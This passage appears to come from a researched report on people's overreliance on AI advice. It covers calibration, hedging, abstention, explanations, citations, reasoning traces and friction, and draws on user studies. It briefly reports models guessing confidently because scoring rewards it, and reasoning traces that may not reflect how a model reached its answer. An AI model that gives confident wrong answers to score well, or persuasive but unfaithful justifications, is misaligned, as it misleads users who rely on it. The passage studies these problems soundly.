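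They propose telling the model in each test question how confident it should be before answering, and setting the penalty for mistakes to match. With a threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle value, but its own formula gives 3.)

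Applying such penalties to the SimpleQA results changes the ranking. A penalty of about one twenty-fifth of a point per wrong answer is enough to put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead of o4-mini. With a 1-point penalty, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −51, both below the zero that a model would score by declining every question. However, neither model was told about a penalty, so they could not adjust for it.

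Kalai and colleagues prove mathematically that ordinary scoring rewards guessing. They did not train otherwise identical models under both scoring rules, so their work doesn't show how much of the guessing in today's products results from ordinary scoring. A peer-reviewed version of their argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in May 2026.

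Developers also write rules about uncertainty. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, says it is better to indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong. The o4-mini result, in which the model declined one question in 100 and answered 75 wrongly, is a reason to test whether a model follows such a rule.

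### What people achieve with the system

Even a careful breakdown of a model's accuracy can overstate how much the model will help people. In the main part of their experiment, Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use one of the three models or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Each person worked through up to two of the ten scenarios as if they were the patient. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

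On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the right action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 66 to 73% of the conversations, well below their scores when they received the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 users had left out important details in their first message. Only 7 of those 16 mentioned more symptoms later. Similar messages could also get different advice. Two users described symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency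 care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

More information was lost between the conversation and the user's decision. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 38.7% were relevant. Users were therefore barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions, which is poor discrimination in the sense used earlier. One user explained a choice by saying that the AI had seemed "pretty confident".

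Tests without real users did not predict these results. On multiple-choice medical exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored over 80% where their human users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, but how often they did so in each scenario had no relationship to how often real people did.

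The participants were healthy people acting out written cases in 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to frightened patients or to newer chatbots, which might ask better questions. But a designer can't assume that users will do as well with a model as its test score suggests. Calling a medical chatbot "95% accurate" would have been correct when doctors wrote out the whole case, but it would have given users little idea of what would happen in a real conversation.

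### Stating a percentage

Telling users about a system's reliability is meant to change what they do with particular answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of 18 studies, separates three steps: becoming sceptical of an answer, checking it, and deciding whether to rely on it. A message can fail because the user doesn't doubt the answer, doubts it but doesn't check it, or checks it and misses the error. Most of the studies measured only reliance, so when a message fails, it is often unclear why.

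A percentage is the most direct way to tell users how reliable the system is. It could be one figure for the whole system ("right on 87% of questions about pairs of drugs") or a separate figure for each answer. Only separate figures can help users decide which of two answers to the same kind of question to trust more.

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which the accuracy people observed often affected their trust and reliance more than the system's stated accuracy or confidence. Early impressions could also persist. Someone who sees a chatbot answer five easy questions correctly may therefore discount a warning that the sixth answer has a 50% chance of being wrong.

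Users also have to understand what a percentage refers to. The skin-cancer system that Ventura and colleagues tested displayed two scores from 0 to 100. The melanoma score came from the model's prediction of whether a mole was cancerous. The reliability score measured how closely the image resembled the model's training images. One case had a melanoma score of 98 and a reliability score of 11, meaning that the model strongly indicated cancer in an image unlike those in its training data. A user who noticed only the 98 would reach a different conclusion from one who understood both scores. Every participant saw both, so the experiment can't show whether displaying them helped.

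### Hedged wording

Chatbots usually express doubt in words. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues compared first-person and impersonal expressions of doubt in a search engine that used a language model to answer medical questions. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues cite this experiment in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) as evidence that first-person expressions of uncertainty can reduce overreliance when people look up information.

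Whether hedging helps in practice depends on which answers the system hedges. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right and hedges 20 of the 100, and the user rejects every hedged answer. If the hedges fall at random, about 16 will be on right answers and 4 on wrong ones, so the user gives up 16 right answers to avoid 4 mistakes. If 12 of the hedges fall on wrong answers instead, the user gives up 8 right answers and avoids 12 mistakes, even though the hedges could be worded identically in both cases.

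A developer can make the second outcome more likely by matching the wording to the model's internal confidence, so that the model sounds doubtful only when its own probabilities are low. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) tried this and, according to Blanchard and colleagues, narrowed the gap between how confident users were in the answers and how often the model was right. The wording can only be as reliable as the internal confidence it is based on. In the table above, answers with stated confidence of 60% and 80% were equally accurate, so translating those figures into "possibly" and "probably" would suggest a difference in accuracy that didn't exist.

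### Describing where the system fails

Another approach is to tell users beforehand which kinds of cases the system tends to get wrong. A chatbot for medicines might tell people that it often misses interactions in lists of four or more drugs. Cabrera and colleagues tested such descriptions in three domains. Blanchard and colleagues report that people who received them were better at catching the AI's errors and relied on it more appropriately. They consider this targeted information more promising than general warnings, though the evidence is limited.

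Ventura and colleagues had less success with a different kind of disclosure. They recruited 418 people in the UK, most without medical knowledge, and showed each of them 15 predictions from the skin-cancer system. For each prediction, participants rated their trust in it, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. They had a reason to be careful because the most accurate estimates earned a bonus.

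Before starting, participants received one of five introductions. One contained no examples, one had examples of confident predictions, one had examples of unconfident predictions, and one had an example of each. The fifth added the limitation that rotating an image, blurring it or changing its brightness could greatly alter the prediction for the same mole.

Only the fifth introduction reliably changed ratings of individual predictions, and only compared with the one that had no examples. The size of this effect varied with the measure used. The fifth introduction had no lasting effect on scores on a general trust questionnaire once the researchers allowed for how trusting people were to begin with. It didn't matter whether the examples were confident or unconfident.

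The difference from Cabrera and colleagues' result may come from the content of the warning. Someone who knows that a chatbot misses interactions in long lists can tell when they have asked about a long list, but knowing that blurring can change a prediction doesn't let them identify which of 15 ordinary photographs the model has misjudged. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, though, because Ventura and colleagues didn't measure whether people acted on the predictions.

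Participants' ratings didn't become better calibrated over the 15 predictions either. People can learn from experience how reliable a system is only if they can tell when it's wrong, and nobody told the participants which predictions were right.

Ventura and colleagues concluded that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction they read beforehand. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, and the system performed better on some sets than on others. The set accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust in individual predictions and the system's performance, and the introduction added about 3%. But part of that 31% comes from how they calculated the gap. They subtracted the system's performance on each set from people's ratings, so the gap would vary between sets even if everyone gave the same ratings. The set accounted for only 6.4% of the variation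 in the ratings themselves, and the introduction added 5.4%, which is weak support for their conclusion.

A description of failures also needs to be revised when the developer updates the model. The model's weak points may have changed, and users relying on an old description would then check the wrong answers.

### General warnings

The most common message is a line under the chat window warning that the system can make mistakes. It costs little to add and applies to every answer, and companies may hope it limits their liability. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that such warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one experiment, Kıyak and colleagues had medical students use ChatGPT to work out diagnoses. Students who saw a warning that it could make mistakes took its advice about as much as students who did not. In another experiment, Spearing and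 colleagues found that measures drawing attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims it had produced.

Even a warning that did work might not be an improvement. Because it is the same for every answer, it can only be expected to make people less willing to accept answers in general. The user from the previous section accepted 72 of a chatbot's 80 right answers and 12 of its 20 wrong ones. If a warning made this user more cautious but no better at spotting errors (in signal detection theory, if their bias moved by half a unit and their sensitivity stayed the same), they would accept about 63 right answers and 8 wrong ones. The warning would prevent 4 mistakes and cause about 9 new ones. That could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer were much more harmful than rejecting a right one, but a message that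 singled out the doubtful answers could prevent the same 4 mistakes while causing fewer new ones.

The legal protection does not appear to be strong either. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline's chatbot misled a customer. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity and that the correct information was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal still held the airline responsible.

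### Declining to answer

A system can withhold a doubtful answer instead of warning users about it, which is called abstention. Its value depends on how well the system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the chatbot in the calibration table answered only when its confidence was 90% or more, it would answer 100 of the 200 questions and get 80% of them right, up from 75% when it answers them all. For that small improvement, it would withhold 70 right answers along with 30 wrong ones. A chatbot with better discrimination could avoid the same errors while declining far fewer questions.

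Abstention may also change how people respond to the answers the AI does give. Wolczynski and colleagues tested this with personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the 455 who passed their checks. Each person made eight decisions, each with four or five options, two of them good. They chose an option, saw a message from the AI, and could then change their choice. Nobody learned whether they or the AI had been right.

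One group received the AI's advice on every decision, while the other saw "No advice available" on two decisions between the third and the sixth. The researchers had told this second group that the AI would give recommendations when its input was likely to be beneficial, but they chose the two decisions at random. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended a good option that differed from the person's first choice in both groups. The main measure was how often people switched to the recommended option.

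| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as expert (115 people) | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

Abstention raised acceptance by 15.1 percentage points among self-rated experts, the users who scored in the top 30% on a questionnaire about financial skill. It lowered acceptance by 5.3 points among the other users, a drop that could be due to chance. The two effects differed significantly (p = 0.016). A test that combined both groups could easily have shown no effect.

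Better advice can't explain the result, since the advice was correct in both groups and the AI declined at random. Actual skill doesn't seem to explain it either, because the difference disappeared when Wolczynski and colleagues replaced people's self-ratings with the accuracy of their first choices.

Abstention seems to have kept the experts from becoming less willing to accept advice. When their first choice was wrong, experts in the two groups accepted advice at similar rates before the AI first abstained (60.6% in the abstention group and 56.7% in the other). Afterwards, the rates were 67.2% and 41.4%. People who considered themselves knowledgeable apparently grew tired of receiving advice on every decision, even though it was always sound. The comparison uses only 182 decisions, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

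Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort. Experts in the abstention group rated the burden of dealing with the advice at 2.14 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64 in the other group, while abstention did not change other participants' ratings. But they estimate that reduced burden accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the 15.1-point increase. Participants also rated the burden after they had finished, so the ratings could partly reflect how they felt about advice they had already accepted or rejected.

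Another difference in the control group might explain the result. On the two decisions where the AI would have declined, it recommended a good option whatever the person had chosen, so it advised some people to abandon a perfectly good choice. That could have annoyed the experts more than the number of messages did. The researchers found that experts who met more disagreement were no less likely to accept advice later, but the control group had so few experts that this check could have missed a modest effect.

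The advice in the experiment was always correct, so the experiment could measure whether experts accepted correct advice but not whether they rejected wrong advice. If abstention makes experts more willing to accept whatever the AI says next, they will also accept more wrong advice. Abstention could still help overall in a real product, where the system would decline the questions it was most likely to get wrong and so leave fewer errors to accept.

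Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that a system should sometimes decline to advise confident, experienced people but always advise those who depend on guidance. Constant advice is risky outside their experiment, because a system that makes mistakes would then answer dependent users even when it is probably wrong, and these users accepted about seven in ten recommendations.

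## Explaining answers and citing sources

An AI system can give reasons for its answers to help users judge them, but these explanations can also increase overreliance. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had people do three kinds of task with an AI system about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their decisions, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. Many researchers had expected explanations to reduce overreliance, because a bad reason should expose a bad answer.

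Earlier experiments looked more encouraging, but in them the AI alone did better than people did, with or without its help. So, as with the used-car listings, people could raise their scores just by accepting more advice. A designer therefore needs to know when an explanation helps users catch an error and when it only makes the answer more convincing.

### The costs and benefits of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argued that overreliance is partly a choice. A person who receives an AI's answer can accept it, work out the answer alone, or check the AI's output. People weigh what each option requires, mainly time and mental effort, against its benefits, such as earning money or avoiding a mistake. They often do this without being aware of it, and take the option that seems most worthwhile.

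On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking the AI's answer much easier than doing the task alone, and only if a right answer is worth the effort of checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier explanations did not meet the first condition. In one experiment, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation broke the meal down into ingredients. Judging the ingredients and adding them up took about as much effort as guessing the total.

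Suppose someone has to find the exit from a maze, and an AI picks the right exit 80% of the time. A right answer is worth $1, and the person values their time at 10 cents a minute. Solving an easy maze alone takes 30 seconds and a hard one 5 minutes. The AI can explain its choice by highlighting its path on the maze, which takes 12 seconds to check in an easy maze and 30 seconds in a hard one. It can also explain by listing the turns in words, which takes 30 seconds to check in an easy maze and 3 minutes in a hard one. If the answer is wrong, checking always reveals it, and the person then has to solve the maze alone.

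| Option | Easy maze, average minutes | Easy maze, $1 reward | Hard maze, average minutes | Hard maze, $1 reward | Hard maze, $4 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer | 0 | $0.80 | 0 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Solve it alone | 0.5 | $0.95 | 5 | $0.50 | $3.50 |
| Check the highlighted path | 0.3 | $0.97 | 1.5 | $0.85 | $3.85 |
| Check the written turns | 0.6 | $0.94 | 4 | $0.60 | $3.60 |

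For example, checking a highlighted path in a hard maze takes half a minute. The AI is wrong in one case in five, which adds 5 minutes. The average is therefore 1.5 minutes, which costs 15 cents and leaves 85 cents.

In the easy maze, people do best by solving it themselves or checking the AI's answer, so they catch its errors with or without an explanation. In the hard maze with a $1 reward, people who get no explanation do best by accepting the answer. Checking becomes the better choice if the explanation highlights the path, but not if it lists the turns in writing. With a $4 reward, even solving the hard maze alone is better than accepting the answer.

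Users also have less reason to check an AI's answers when it is more reliable. If it were right 95% of the time, accepting its answer to a hard $1 maze would be worth $0.95, while checking the highlighted path would be worth about $0.93. Users may therefore accept most of the errors that remain, which is reasonable when only a dollar is at stake but less so when a mistake harms someone else.

### The maze experiments

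Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. Participants chose among four exits with help from a simulated AI. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in a pilot. When the AI was wrong, its explanation showed a path that went through a wall.

The first experiment varied maze difficulty. When people saw only the AI's answer, they accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes (25 by 25 squares) than in easy ones (10 by 10). Highlighting the AI's path reduced overreliance in hard mazes (50 by 50) but made no detectable difference in easy or medium ones. The researchers had expected a reduction in medium mazes as well.

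The second experiment compared highlighted paths with written turns. People accepted more wrong answers with the written turns in both medium and hard mazes. *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, notes that written turns did not reduce overreliance at any level of difficulty. A third, exploratory experiment made errors in hard mazes more obvious. In one version, the highlighted path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

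In the fourth experiment, participants accepted fewer wrong answers in hard mazes when each correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than 1 cent. The fifth experiment measured how much people valued explanations. Participants chose between 100 credits for working with the AI's answer alone and fewer credits for working with an explanation as well, and the researchers adjusted the smaller amount until it stabilized. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

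These results fit the cost-benefit account well, but the explanations, unlike most, included a visible sign whenever the answer was wrong, and people could recognise it without special knowledge. A paragraph defending a wrong medical answer may contain no such sign.

### Explanations and sources in chatbot answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the kind of explanations chatbots write. They asked 308 US adults eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered each question and was wrong half the time, though nobody told the participants this.

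The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why the right answer to each question was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. Both times, it gave a paragraph of supporting detail. Participants saw Theta's answer alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both. The last column of the table is the average of the right answers accepted and the wrong answers rejected.

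| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Even with sources, though, people did little better than the 50% they would have scored by accepting every answer.

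Of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, 3 contained a contradiction that could have alerted users to the error. In the Brazil question, Theta answered yes but said that Brazil had about 213 million of South America's roughly 430 million people, or about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Most people therefore still accepted the wrong answer despite a contradiction, and the comparison rests on only three questions with contradictory explanations. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions, which would spare users some of the effort.

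### Why a citation can help more than a fluent explanation

A model can give a fluent justification for a wrong answer, as ChatGPT did in preparing this experiment. Someone who doesn't know the subject then has to check the justification as well as the answer. A citation can reduce that work by pointing to text the model didn't write. For the man taking sertraline, a chatbot's explanation of how two drugs affect blood clotting may be harder to check than its answer. A sentence quoted from the drug's leaflet, with a link to the right paragraph, might take him less than a minute to check. A link to a long clinical guideline would save him much less time.

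Users benefit from a cited source only if they open it, and 189 of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants never opened one. Those who opened a source spent an average of 2.11 minutes on the question, compared with 1.08 minutes for those who had sources but didn't open them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Part of this difference may be because careful people are more likely to click. Participants received a flat fee, so the extra minute earned them nothing, and the cost-benefit account would predict few clicks.

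Links can affect people who never open them. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. This caused no visible harm here, since people who didn't open the links accepted 75.8% of wrong answers, compared with 80.5% when Theta supplied no links. But all the links were real and relevant, and most of the information on the linked pages was accurate.

Kim and colleagues cite one evaluation which found that AI search engines often cited sources inaccurately and made unsupported statements, and another in which ChatGPT invented medical sources. An invented source is easy to detect if the link is dead and the user clicks on it. A real page that doesn't support the claim takes longer to detect, because the user has to read enough of it to be sure. And if the source contains the same mistake as the answer, a user who checks it will become more confident in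 the mistake.

### Putting the evidence on the same screen

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, made sources easier to reach. They showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, an AI system gave a true-or-false verdict and its certainty as a percentage, along with two documents that opened in the same window. Participants could use the verdict or do more research.

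Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. This is a much higher rate than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, though the tasks differed, and someone who opens a document may not read it. Participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the incorrect ones. They distinguished between the two well compared with the earlier results, but every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped.

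The experiment gave some people reasons for the verdict and others reasons for the system's level of certainty, while a control group saw only the verdict and percentage. The three groups did not differ reliably in how much they relied on the system. However, 83% of the control group opened all the documents, compared with 57% of those who read reasons for the verdict and 55% of those who read reasons for the certainty level. People seem to have used the explanations partly as a substitute for the evidence, which could be dangerous if a system's explanations are often wrong.

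One claim, that a windmill could never generate as much energy as people had used to build it, shows how evidence and explanation can work together. According to a document's headline, a professor had not said this. In its explanation, the system quoted the words "never generate" from that headline and treated them as agreeing with the claim. Readers could see the mistake if the headline was on screen, but would have had trouble noticing it from the explanation alone.

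### Partial explanations

If explanations can make people stop reading, a designer might give only part of an explanation and let users work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this in two studies. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network whose links had different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Each person received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

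Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from the explanations. The advantage of full explanations counts against withholding information to make people think. In tasks like these, where users can check an explanation directly, the missing part may be what they need to find the error. The result doesn't rule out other kinds of friction. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reduced overreliance with designs that made people engage with an explanation.

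### Showing the model's reasoning

Many recent language models write intermediate text, often called a reasoning trace, before answering. Developers can show users the trace, a summary of it, or a separate explanation written afterwards. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared these options on questions from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam.

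The 125 participants had finished high school, so they could follow an argument about physics but probably couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers, four of them right, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. One of the five groups saw only the answer. The others also saw the raw reasoning of the model DeepSeek R1, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. The figures below for wrong answers are calculated from the reported accuracy rates.

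| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| Raw reasoning | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| Summary of reasoning | 65% | 52% | 13 points |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The overall rates don't clearly support the second conclusion, because the gap between how often people accepted right and wrong answers was the same with raw reasoning. People shown arguments on both sides were mainly less ready to accept any answer, so such arguments would be the better choice where accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. But each group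 judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of six or eight points between groups could easily be due to chance.

In a larger experiment, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied which errors in displayed reasoning people notice. For *Critical or Compliant?*, they showed each of 800 people one picture with a short moral scenario, followed by a model's reasoning and verdict. They had planted an error in the reasoning in some cases, and they asked each person whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

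| Reasoning shown | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| A missing step | 39.4% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |

Readers are worst at noticing missing steps, because they have to know what should have been there. They can find a contradiction by comparing two statements, and an invented detail by looking back at the picture. Park and colleagues also examined reasoning from six models and found that omissions were the most common error.

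Confident phrases such as "without doubt" made errors harder to notice. Compared with neutral wording, they lowered the odds of reporting an error by about 39%, which would reduce a 50% chance to about 38%. They barely changed how much people agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. People would probably miss more errors in ordinary use, where nobody asks them whether the reasoning contains one.

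### Whether the reasoning shown produced the answer

Users often take displayed reasoning as a record of how the system reached its answer. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and 9 treated its responses as an at least partly accurate account of how it had worked. Three others, all knowledgeable about language models, strongly disagreed.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes three qualities of explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent, useful if it helps them reach their goal, and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. A plausible explanation may be neither useful nor faithful.

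Palod and colleagues cite research showing that reasoning traces do not necessarily reflect how a model reached its answer, and that a model can reach right answers through intermediate text that makes no sense to a reader. They also report that popular products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries rather than the raw text. Users therefore have no good way to tell whether the steps they see produced the answer.

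An explanation's faithfulness to the model's actual reasoning matters less when the user only wants to check the answer. Whether a path through a maze crosses a wall, or a mathematical proof is valid, doesn't depend on how the model arrived at it. Faithfulness matters when the user wants to know about the process itself, for instance whether a lender's model used an applicant's postcode, or when the law entitles someone to an explanation of a decision. It also matters to anyone who takes sound reasoning in one case as a sign that the system will reason soundly in the next.

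### A test for designers

For any explanation, a designer can ask whether a particular user could use it to detect a particular kind of error in the time available. A chatbot that answers questions about medicines would need different explanations for different errors.

| Error in the answer | Explanation that might expose it | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot misstates its source | The relevant sentence, quoted beside the claim | Compare two sentences |
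| It overlooks one pair in a list of six drugs | A grid of all 15 pairs, with a result for each | Look for an empty cell |
| It repeats a mistake from an outdated source | None that most patients could check | Ask a pharmacist |

The designer can test these guesses by planting each kind of error in some replies, leaving other replies correct, and giving people about as much time as they would normally spend. One group would see only the answers, and another would also see the explanation. The test needs correct replies because some people report errors that aren't there, as 15.5% of Park and colleagues' participants did when the reasoning was sound. An explanation passes the test if it helps people reject more wrong answers without making them reject many more right ones.

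Asking users whether they found the explanation convincing is no substitute. In Kim and colleagues' study, when Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, participants rated how well it had justified that answer at 2.81 out of 7 if it gave no explanation and 5.51 if it gave one.

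## Deciding which moments deserve friction

People accept many wrong answers even when the evidence is on the same screen, so a designer may want to interrupt them first. Interrupting them at every answer would waste their time and lead them to reject some good advice. Friction is worth adding only where its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

p × d × L > t + (1 − p) × r × G

- p is the chance that the advice is wrong.
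- d is the fall in the chance that the user accepts wrong advice.
- L is the loss if they accept it.
- t is the value of the user's time.
- r is the added chance that the user rejects right advice.
- G is the loss from each such rejection.

Suppose an AI assistant tells an office manager that an invoice is genuine. If the manager pays a fake invoice, the firm loses the money, and if the manager holds back a genuine one, the firm pays a late fee. The illustrative inputs are p = 0.05, d = 0.16, t = $0.50 and r = 0.02. Only the value of d comes from an experiment, which the next section describes.

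| | $5,000 invoice | $50 invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from paying a fake (L) | $5,000 | $50 |
| Loss from holding back a genuine one (G) | $200 | $2 |
| Benefit of friction: 0.05 × 0.16 × L | $40.00 | $0.40 |
| Cost in time | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Cost in rejected right advice: 0.95 × 0.02 × G | $3.80 | $0.04 |
| Total cost | $4.30 | $0.54 |

For the large invoice, the benefit is about nine times the cost. For the small one, the interruption costs slightly more than it saves.

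### Which input matters most

Doubling p, d or L doubles the benefit, but L varies far more than the other two, from a few dollars to many thousands, while p and d can't exceed 1. If the other inputs are the same as for the large invoice, the benefit of friction exceeds its cost once L passes about $540. A high p can still justify friction when little is at stake. If the assistant were wrong about half of all $50 invoices, the benefit would be $4.00 and the cost $0.52.

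The main source of cost also changes with the stakes. For the small invoice, almost all of the cost is time, so a quicker prompt would help. For the large one, 88% of the cost comes from rejecting correct advice, so saving a few seconds makes little difference. The value of t should also cover more than time, since *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that too much disruption can increase mental load, worsen performance and reduce trust.

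The value of d depends partly on how often people see prompts, an effect that a designer will miss by judging each prompt separately. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, warn that large numbers of alerts can lead doctors to override important ones along with the trivial ones. Suppose the assistant checks 1,000 invoices, of which 20 are large. Prompts on the large ones alone have a net benefit of $714. Prompts on all 1,000 would have a net benefit of $579 if d stayed at 0.16, but a net loss of $315 if the extra prompts cut d to 0.04.

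### Recognising a high-stakes moment

A system rarely knows p or L, so the designer has to choose signs that they are high.

One sign of a large loss is that the user can't undo the action. A user can restore an old draft of a letter, but can't take back a letter they've sent or a tablet they've swallowed. What the user is about to do matters more here than the topic. A student writing an essay on blood thinners and a patient deciding whether to take one might ask a chatbot the same question.

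Effects on other people are another sign that a moment deserves friction, because users may check too little when someone else would bear the loss. The designer should include that person's loss in L.

Low model confidence suggests a high p. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a form of "selective friction" that puts a yellow flag beside uncertain predictions. The user still sees every prediction and makes the decision. The design depends on well-calibrated uncertainty estimates and on users having learned what the flag means. If the estimates were poor, the flag would miss many wrong answers and mark many right ones.

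p is also higher when the chatbot disagrees with the user's own view. In the earlier example of 100 questions about medicines, the chatbot was wrong on 12 of the 42 questions where it disagreed with the user's first answer (29%) and on 8 of the other 58 (14%). Friction is also more likely to change the outcome when the two disagree, because people who already agree with the advice nearly always keep their answer. But the chatbot was right in most of the disagreements, so a prompt should get the user to check the answer without implying that it is wrong.

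An unusual request is a weaker sign that a moment deserves friction. It may fall outside the cases that testers used to measure the system's reliability, in which case nobody knows p. It may also be a sign of a mistake or fraud, as when someone makes a first payment to a new account. But people sometimes have good reasons for unusual requests, and interrupting them can then do harm.

Because the rule multiplies p by L, no single sign is enough to decide whether a prompt is needed. A doubtful film recommendation can go through without one. High confidence doesn't remove the need for a prompt when the stakes are high. If the assistant were wrong about only 1% of $5,000 invoices, the benefit of a prompt would still be $8.00 and the cost $4.46.

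### A hard stop that worked too well

Strom and colleagues (2010) ran a randomized trial in Philadelphia of an alert that added strong friction to real prescriptions. The alert targeted the combination of the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which makes bleeding much more likely. Strom called this one of the very few drug interactions "that have been shown to matter". The alert interrupted doctors' own orders rather than advice from an AI system, but its designers also had to decide when friction was justified.

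Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's medical organisation, describes three levels of alert. A soft stop only warns the doctor, and a hard stop blocks the order. The trial used the third, a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the doctor certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to this alert or to the hospitals' usual procedure, in which a pharmacist stepped in.

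The clinicians' orders triggered 342 alerts. Clinicians gave the desired response to 57.2% of alerts with the nearly hard stop, compared with 13.5% under the usual procedure. PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary on a US patient-safety site, notes that clinicians ignore many warnings, especially those they consider unimportant. Judged by how often clinicians responded as intended, the new alert worked much better than the usual procedure.

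After about six months, the university's ethics board ended the trial because four patients in the nearly-hard-stop group had waited too long for drugs they needed, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. Penn Medicine reports that none of them came to harm. The same board had at first refused to approve the trial because the new alert seemed so obviously better that leaving some patients without it would be unethical.

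The main measure could not have revealed the problem, because it counted a "desired response" whenever the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, even if the patient needed it. The new alert stopped about 44 more orders per 100 alerts and caused about 2 known delays per 100. To judge whether the benefit outweighed the harm, one would need to know how many of the 44 orders would have caused bleeding and how harmful the delays might have been.

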